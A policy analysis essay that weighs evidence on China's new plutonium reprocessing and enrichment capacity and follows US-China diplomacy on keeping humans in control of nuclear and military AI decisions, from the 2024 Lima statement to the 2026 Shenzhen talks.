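In *China has started operation of its demonstration reprocessing plant*, Zhang (2026) infers, partly from steam, that China has opened its first large civilian reprocessing plant, at Jinta in Gansu province. China has not announced the opening. Reprocessing needs steam to dissolve the fuel and heat the chemicals, and a gas-fired boiler house with six tall stacks apparently supplies it. An image from 11 November 2024 shows light plumes over the stacks. Another, from 26 January 2026, shows clear plumes there and steam rising from the plant itself.

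The method works best in winter because warm air can hide the plumes, so a summer image without them would prove little. Plumes also show only that the boilers are on, and operators might run boilers to test equipment or heat buildings, so the images alone would not be enough. Zhang combines them with Chinese accounts and concludes that the plant started by mid-2025, perhaps as early as late 2024.

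Kobayashi's *Satellite Image Analysis* (2026), written for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, also finds regular steam from January 2026 and draws the same conclusion. It cites Zhang's post, so the two readings are not fully independent. Zhang thinks CNNC had finished building the second plant on the site by November 2024 and may already be running it, while Kobayashi expects it to be ready by the early 2030s. A third plant is under construction.

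Each plant can treat 200 tons of used fuel a year, and about 1 percent of that is plutonium, which gives Zhang's figure of 2 tons a year. China's older pilot plant may already have built up a large stock. According to a conference report that Zhang cites, it reached its nominal capacity in 2017 and has made about 500 kilograms a year since, for a total of 4 to 5 tons by 2026. Kobayashi dates stable operation to about 2019, which would lower the total by about a ton. Even so, China probably has more separated plutonium in its civilian program than in its weapons program. In its last declaration, for the end of 2016, China reported 40.9 kilograms of civilian plutonium.

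The new plants should supply the CFR-600 breeders, two reactors on the coast of Fujian province. In May Zhang expected the second to run on Chinese MOX fuel, because CNNC had built a MOX plant at Jinta that seemed intended to supply it. Such a reactor would use about 1 ton of plutonium a year, half of what one reprocessing plant produces.

By November, Zhang (2026) was reporting that the second breeder had probably begun trial operation in the fall and that, according to an industry source, it was using Russian HEU, like the first. Nobody has publicly reported a delivery, so the claim about Russian fuel rests mainly on that one unnamed source. It fits what Chinese experts had told Zhang, that China would probably keep using Russian fuel if its own wasn't ready. If the source is right, Jinta is separating plutonium for breeders that don't yet need it, and the stock will grow faster than Zhang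 expected in May.

### More enrichment than the reactors need

CNNC is also finishing three large centrifuge plants, one at each of its main enrichment sites. Zhang's posts from September 2026 give these capacities:

| Site | Operating in September 2026 (million SWU a year) | With the new plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lanzhou | 4.4 | 5.9–6.4 |
| Hanzhong | 2.6 | 4.1–4.6 |
| Emeishan | 4.0 | 5.5–6.0 |
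| Total | 11.0 | 15.5–17.0 |

In his first September post, Zhang estimated that China's total enrichment capacity would reach about 14.4 million SWU a year by late 2026 or 2027, which he judged to be enough for the 110 gigawatts of nuclear power China plans to have by 2030. He assumes that each gigawatt needs 0.13 million SWU a year, so 110 gigawatts would need 14.3 million. But the 14.4 million excludes the new plant at Emeishan, and the capacity will be ready about three years before the reactors.

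In October Zhang raised his projection to about 15.4 million SWU a year by the end of 2026 and concluded that the expansion likely serves the weapons buildup as well as nuclear power. He considers Emeishan the most likely source of any new HEU. The excess over the 2030 requirement is about 1.1 million SWU a year, enough to produce 5.7 tons of HEU annually, nearly all of the extra 6 tons that 1,000 warheads would need.

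The timing is suggestive too. In a 2020 paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, Zhang estimated that China might have built up as much as 30 million SWU of surplus enrichment and might need no new capacity until at least 2025. Yet CNNC resumed work at Emeishan in late 2020, a few months after construction of the silo fields began.

Civilian demand could also explain the surplus. CNNC wants to sell enrichment abroad, and Zhang expected in 2020 that China's own reactors would need between 18 and 32 million SWU a year by 2040, so the company may be building early to meet that demand. With the surplus, China could make the HEU without cutting into its reactor fuel, but no satellite image or document yet shows that it is doing so.

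### Are the breeders for weapons?

Most of the public argument has been about China's breeder reactors rather than enrichment. The Pentagon says the two CFR-600 breeders "will reestablish China's ability to produce weapons-grade plutonium", according to the Federation of American Scientists. It also notes that China has called the CFR-600 a "national defense investment project". China says the reactors are civilian.

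The Institute for Science and International Security makes the fullest case for concern. In *China's Plutonium Production for Nuclear Weapons*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues estimate that each reactor could make 130 to 165 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year in its blanket. They think China will probably need a new source of plutonium if it wants more than 1,000 warheads. They are less worried about the reactor-grade plutonium from Jinta. They also suspect that China may have kept the old production reactor at Guangyuan able to restart, but they call this highly uncertain, and Zhang reports that the reactor's decommissioning began after 1990.

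Robert Rust and Sulgiye Park, writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists in 2024, objected that breeders are a complicated and inefficient way to make weapons plutonium. They added that Russia and China began working together on the technology in 1992 and agreed on the fuel supply in 1999, long before the new silos. This history is good evidence that China did not start the program for the current buildup, but it is little evidence of what China will do with the plutonium. The efficiency argument would be stronger if China had to build the reactors for weapons alone. Albright and colleagues reply that since China has built them anyway, weapon-grade plutonium would be a cheap by-product of making electricity.

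Russia's conditions are a more serious obstacle. Under its export rules, Russia may send HEU to China only if neither the fuel nor anything made with it is used for military purposes, as IPFM's *Russian laws prohibit military use of HEU supplied to China* (2024) explains. The two countries' 2018 agreement on the CFR-600 has a similar clause. Albright and colleagues read the agreement as covering only the first reactor. IPFM's *Russia to supply MOX fuel for China's CFR-600 reactor* (2024) argues that it applies beyond the first reactor, because the clause also covers Russian technology and whatever China produces with it.

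Zhang's November report may make this dispute less important for now. If the second reactor is burning Russian HEU, the export rules apply to its plutonium whichever reading of the 2018 agreement is correct. Those rules would offer less protection once China switched to its own fuel, and in either case they depend on Russia to enforce them. Albright and colleagues doubt that Russia, which relies heavily on Chinese trade during its war in Ukraine, would confront China over a violation or even learn of one.

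In May 2026 Zhang called on Beijing to resume its plutonium declarations, a step that would address part of the problem without waiting for Russia. The declarations would not rule out that China was using the blankets for weapons, but others could compare the declared amounts with the plants' output.

Zhang had gone further in 2020, when he wrote that China had "no convincing rationale for rushing to build commercial-scale reprocessing facilities" or breeders. He recommended storing used fuel and postponing a large reprocessing plant that China was then discussing with France. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center proposed that China, Japan and the United States pause commercial reprocessing together, noting that Beijing had objected to Japan's plant at Rokkasho. China has instead finished two plants at Jinta and started a third. Both of its breeders are apparently running on Russian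 uranium, so China has even less need to hurry than it did in 2020.

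## Unofficial US-China talks and the 2024 statement on human control

From 7 to 11 July 2025, the Project on Managing the Atom held a Track II dialogue with Chinese experts, organized with the American Academy of Arts and Sciences and the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences. Steven Miller, the Project's co-principal investigator, led the American Academy's delegation. The account below is based on *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction* (Peach, 2026), by Kaitlin Peach, a nuclear policy fellow at the American Academy. It is therefore one organizer's version, and it attributes views to "U.S." or "Chinese" participants without naming them.

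After the dialogue, the delegation met with several organizations, two universities, and US Embassy staff in Beijing. After returning home, it briefed two State Department offices, one responsible for strategic stability and the other for coordinating China policy. These briefings are the clearest way such talks could influence policy, but Peach does not report what the officials did with the information.

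Peach names no member of the delegation except Miller, so it is unclear from her account whether Hui Zhang took part. Zhang has talked with many Chinese experts for his estimates, which is different from joining an organized dialogue. In 2024, the organizers of the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, invited the Project's executive director, Francesca Giovannini, to speak on a panel (Huang 2024, *Interview with Francesca Giovannini*).

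### What each side feared

The Americans asked whether China would keep to minimum deterrence and no first use while its arsenal grew. The Chinese participants replied that people in China now considered the existing arsenal too small even for minimum deterrence, given regional security and proliferation concerns. This bears on Zhang's question of whether China is abandoning minimum deterrence. If the minimum rises with the threat, China can keep the policy in name and still build many more warheads, and American planners could infer little from the policy about where the buildup might stop.

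Many of the Chinese participants worried about Golden Dome, the missile defense system that President Trump proposed in 2025. It would put interceptors in space, and China fears that these could also attack satellites. The Americans conceded that Golden Dome could be destabilizing, but said that it would be expensive and slow to build and was unlikely to work before Trump left office. This offers China limited reassurance because its own missiles and silos also take years to build, so if it expects American defenses in the 2030s, it has a reason to start building now.

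The two sides also discussed the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites the month before. The Americans feared that the strikes would push Iran to build a bomb, perhaps with North Korean help. The Chinese objected that the attacks came in the middle of negotiations and worried about the precedent for civilian nuclear plants. Participants disagreed over whether the sites were military or peaceful, but discussed at length how to get Iran's nuclear material back under international inspection.

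They made four suggestions:

- talks on managing incidents at sea and in space, so that a conventional clash would be less likely to turn nuclear
- advance notice of missile launches
- further Track II dialogues
- engagement on the responsible use of emerging technologies that affect strategic stability

None of these would require China to reveal or limit its warheads, so Beijing could accept them more easily, but they would not slow the buildup. Giovannini had suggested similar steps in 2024, including notice of missile tests. She told Huang that China prefers to agree on principles before it discusses policies, while the United States considers principles too abstract and wants specific measures. The participants' list consists mostly of specific measures, although the most prominent nuclear understanding between the two governments is a principle.

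### The sentence from Lima

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House summary. The connection to AI comes from the surrounding paragraph, in which the two leaders also agreed to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI prudently. The sentence itself does not mention AI.

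China's foreign ministry issued its own summary the next day. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites the Chinese text when reporting that both presidents stressed human control. The US account is therefore not the only source for the principle.

Chinese experts sometimes describe the 2024 statement more broadly. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University refers to a consensus that nuclear weapons must remain under human control. The American text covers only the decision to use them. Sun's wording could also cover, for example, an unmanned submarine that carries a nuclear weapon, even if a human had ordered its launch. He may not have intended the difference, but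 negotiators would have to resolve it before turning the principle into rules.

The sentence is also narrower than US policy. In 2022 the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop, meaning actively involved, for any action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to some of the warning and analysis that reach a president before any decision. In September 2024, 61 states backed a document with similar language at a summit on military AI in Seoul, but China declined to join.

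Two months later Xi accepted the shorter version. Beijing may have objected to the longer wording, but its refusal to endorse the Seoul document doesn't prove this, because the document covered much else. In Lima, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, why China had changed its position. Sullivan said only the Chinese could explain their decision, according to the White House transcript.

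### Who prepared the way

Britain, France and the United States had made the broader pledge together in 2022, at a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. Later that month, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first government dialogue on AI. Biden and Xi had endorsed the dialogue at their November 2023 summit in Woodside, California.

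The Geneva meeting produced no joint statement or new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American limits on chip exports. The delegations also had different purposes. The foreign ministry department that handles North America led China's delegation, and Beijing seemed to treat the talks mainly as a way to steady the relationship. The White House and the State Department sent specialists in AI safety and critical technologies.

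An unofficial group had already reached the understanding that the presidents would announce in Lima. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy had been running a Track II dialogue on AI and national security for about five years. Shortly before the Geneva talks, Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reported that the participants agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. They had kept their work quiet, partly to help the two governments become confident enough to discuss the subject directly.

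This dialogue may have helped, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Washington had adopted the principle before the experts published their understanding, so any influence would have mattered most in Beijing, where decisions are hardest to trace. Sullivan said only that the two countries did not have the agreement at Woodside and did have it in Lima.

None of these accounts credits the Harvard project with the statement. The July 2025 talks took place almost eight months after the statement, so they could not have contributed to it. Peach cites the statement as an example of what a nonbinding agreement can do. Giovannini and Miller have said more about the weaknesses of relying on a human in the loop.

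### What a human in the loop leaves out

Giovannini told Huang that the human-in-the-loop pledge was sincere but "a little bit vague and superficial." She said that Biden and Xi had agreed on it. But the interview came out on 8 November 2024, eight days before they met in Lima, so she could not have been judging the Lima text. She may have been thinking of Woodside, where the leaders agreed only to hold talks on AI, or of the American pledge.

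Her objection still applies to that text. A promise about the final decision leaves unclear where AI will be used in the many smaller decisions that lead up to it. Giovannini thought governments would use AI in those decisions anyway, because they badly want real-time information about their adversaries. She also expected an arms race in AI for nuclear command and control. She proposed that people who know the other country deeply check what the machines produce.

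Miller and Toni Erskine, a political scientist at the Australian National University, develop the problem further in *Computer says, “war”?* (Erskine and Miller 2026), which introduces a collection of 13 articles on how AI could affect a state's decision to go to war. They distinguish three ways AI could affect nuclear use. A government could let AI make the decision, a leader could rely on its advice, or AI could change the military balance and so give a leader new reasons to strike.

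They find almost no government interested in letting AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence addresses that danger but not the other two. A leader who receives a machine's assessment during a crisis may not understand how the system produced it and may not have time to check it. People also tend to defer to computers, a habit known as automation bias. The leader might then do little more than approve the software's conclusion.

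Erskine and Miller also doubt that there would be only one loop. The United States has 18 intelligence organizations, many of them rivals, and each might build its own AI system. A president could then face several conflicting AI assessments, or a single compromise whose origins nobody could explain.

The third danger is especially relevant to China because of its no-first-use policy. If AI helped the United States track mobile missiles and submarines, Chinese leaders might doubt that enough of their weapons would survive a first strike. They could respond by building more or by preparing to launch sooner. A human would still make every decision, so neither response would break the Lima commitment.

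Preparing to launch sooner would leave less time for human judgment. American officials suspect that China is moving toward launch on warning, which means firing before incoming warheads land, and they cite its new silos as evidence. Su and colleagues found no direct link between AI and China's early-warning work, but they quote a retired Chinese missile officer, Yang Chengjun, who claimed in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes." With so little time, a leader would depend heavily on the warning system.

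The best-known false alarm shows why a human at the top is not enough. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged that the alarm was false. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, Soviet leaders would still have controlled the launch decision, so the Lima standard would have been met either way. Petrov's skepticism helped, but he was much lower in the chain of command, and the Lima sentence does not protect positions like his.

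John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI center, worries most about systems outside nuclear command. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), he reports no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Giovannini had said integration was already happening, but her examples were simulations and missile trajectories, so the two do not necessarily disagree. Shanahan considers it almost certain that AI will enter neighboring systems, such as intelligence sensors and conventional weapons. Nuclear commanders might then rely on AI output without knowing that it came from AI. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

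The two governments have not defined human control either. It could mean that a person must approve each action, or only that a person supervises and can intervene. Su and colleagues found that the Chinese term for "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software and technical systems, while the American term also covers planning, decision-making and the direction of forces. A promise to keep AI out of such systems would therefore cover different things in each country.

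There is also no way to check compliance. The statement is nonbinding and includes no inspections, and the methods used to monitor bomb material would not help much. The satellite images in which Zhang can find a new reprocessing plant cannot show whether software has ranked the targets on a general's screen. Sun lists verification and mistrust among the main obstacles to going further, and he considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

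Some countries without nuclear weapons object to the principle itself. Their officials have said in private meetings that stressing human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. According to Su and colleagues, the United States wanted wider support for a 2023 declaration on military AI, so it dropped the principle from the text in response to such objections.

### The case for a first step

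Discussing the Lima statement, Sullivan told reporters that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. But he argued that "you need to start somewhere," and that two nuclear powers with advanced AI were running a long-term risk if they could not agree on anything in either field.

Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) similarly argues that the statement eased fears that a major power might automate its launch decisions, and that it showed agreement was possible. Shanahan calls the statement important, but only a beginning.

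For the most part, Biden and Xi gave up something neither of them wanted, but that isn't a reason to dismiss their promise. Governments may find automation more tempting as weapons get faster, and it's easier to rule out an option before the armed forces depend on it. The statement also suited China's preference for starting with principles. How much it reduces the risk depends on whether the two governments use it to agree on something more specific.

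Sun has proposed ways to do that. China and the United States could ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle, or extend it to other strategic weapons. They could also divide nuclear operations into steps and identify where AI would be most dangerous, which would answer much of Giovannini's criticism. But on military matters, Sun advises deepening agreement on principles before starting substantive talks. Participants in the July 2025 dialogue, however, called for more communication between the two militaries.

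### From Lima to Shenzhen

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, Sullivan had received no assurance that the new administration would follow up on the statement. Peach reports that participants in the July talks hoped Trump and Xi would discuss nuclear weapons, but the two leaders focused on economics when they met that October.

Formal arms control was meanwhile breaking down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 and no treaty replaced it. The NPT review conference later ended without agreement. China had already refused to discuss its stockpile at the summit planned for Beijing in May. Giovannini explained in 2024 that Beijing has long refused three-way arms talks with the United States and Russia while each of them has more than 5,000 nuclear weapons.

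The Beijing summit did restart official talks on AI. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to a government dialogue. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but found them hard to combine with competition. According to Geopolitechs, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That is a different problem from nuclear command. By July, former US officials were defending the talks as a way to learn about China's AI advances and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

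On 24 September, a commerce ministry spokesman announced that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue within the trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trade talks are held regularly, which could help keep AI on the agenda. But a tariff dispute could interrupt them, and trade officials do not control nuclear forces.

Xi was in Washington that week for a state visit. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted curbs. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they nevertheless agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round due in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The channel is the most practical step since Lima and resembles the July 2025 proposal on emerging technologies. Xinhua did not specify what would count as an incident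 or who would answer a call. If the channel reached only civilian officials, it would be little use when a military system failed.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement would cover far more than nuclear weapons. But Bessent referred both to "any military decisions" and to "major military actions", and the narrower wording could exclude most of what an army does with AI.

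The Lima statement was short, but both governments put it in writing. The Shenzhen understanding rests on Bessent's description. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work more than a week later, so it is too early to treat it as an extension of the 2024 commitment.

Some American researchers still consider this the most promising area for progress. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) announces a University of Pennsylvania project to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing might accept. Its premise is that governments may find it easier to cooperate on questions that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other AI or nuclear questions. Trump and Xi will have another chance to make progress at the G20 summit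 in Miami in mid-December, although they also have a tariff truce to settle there.
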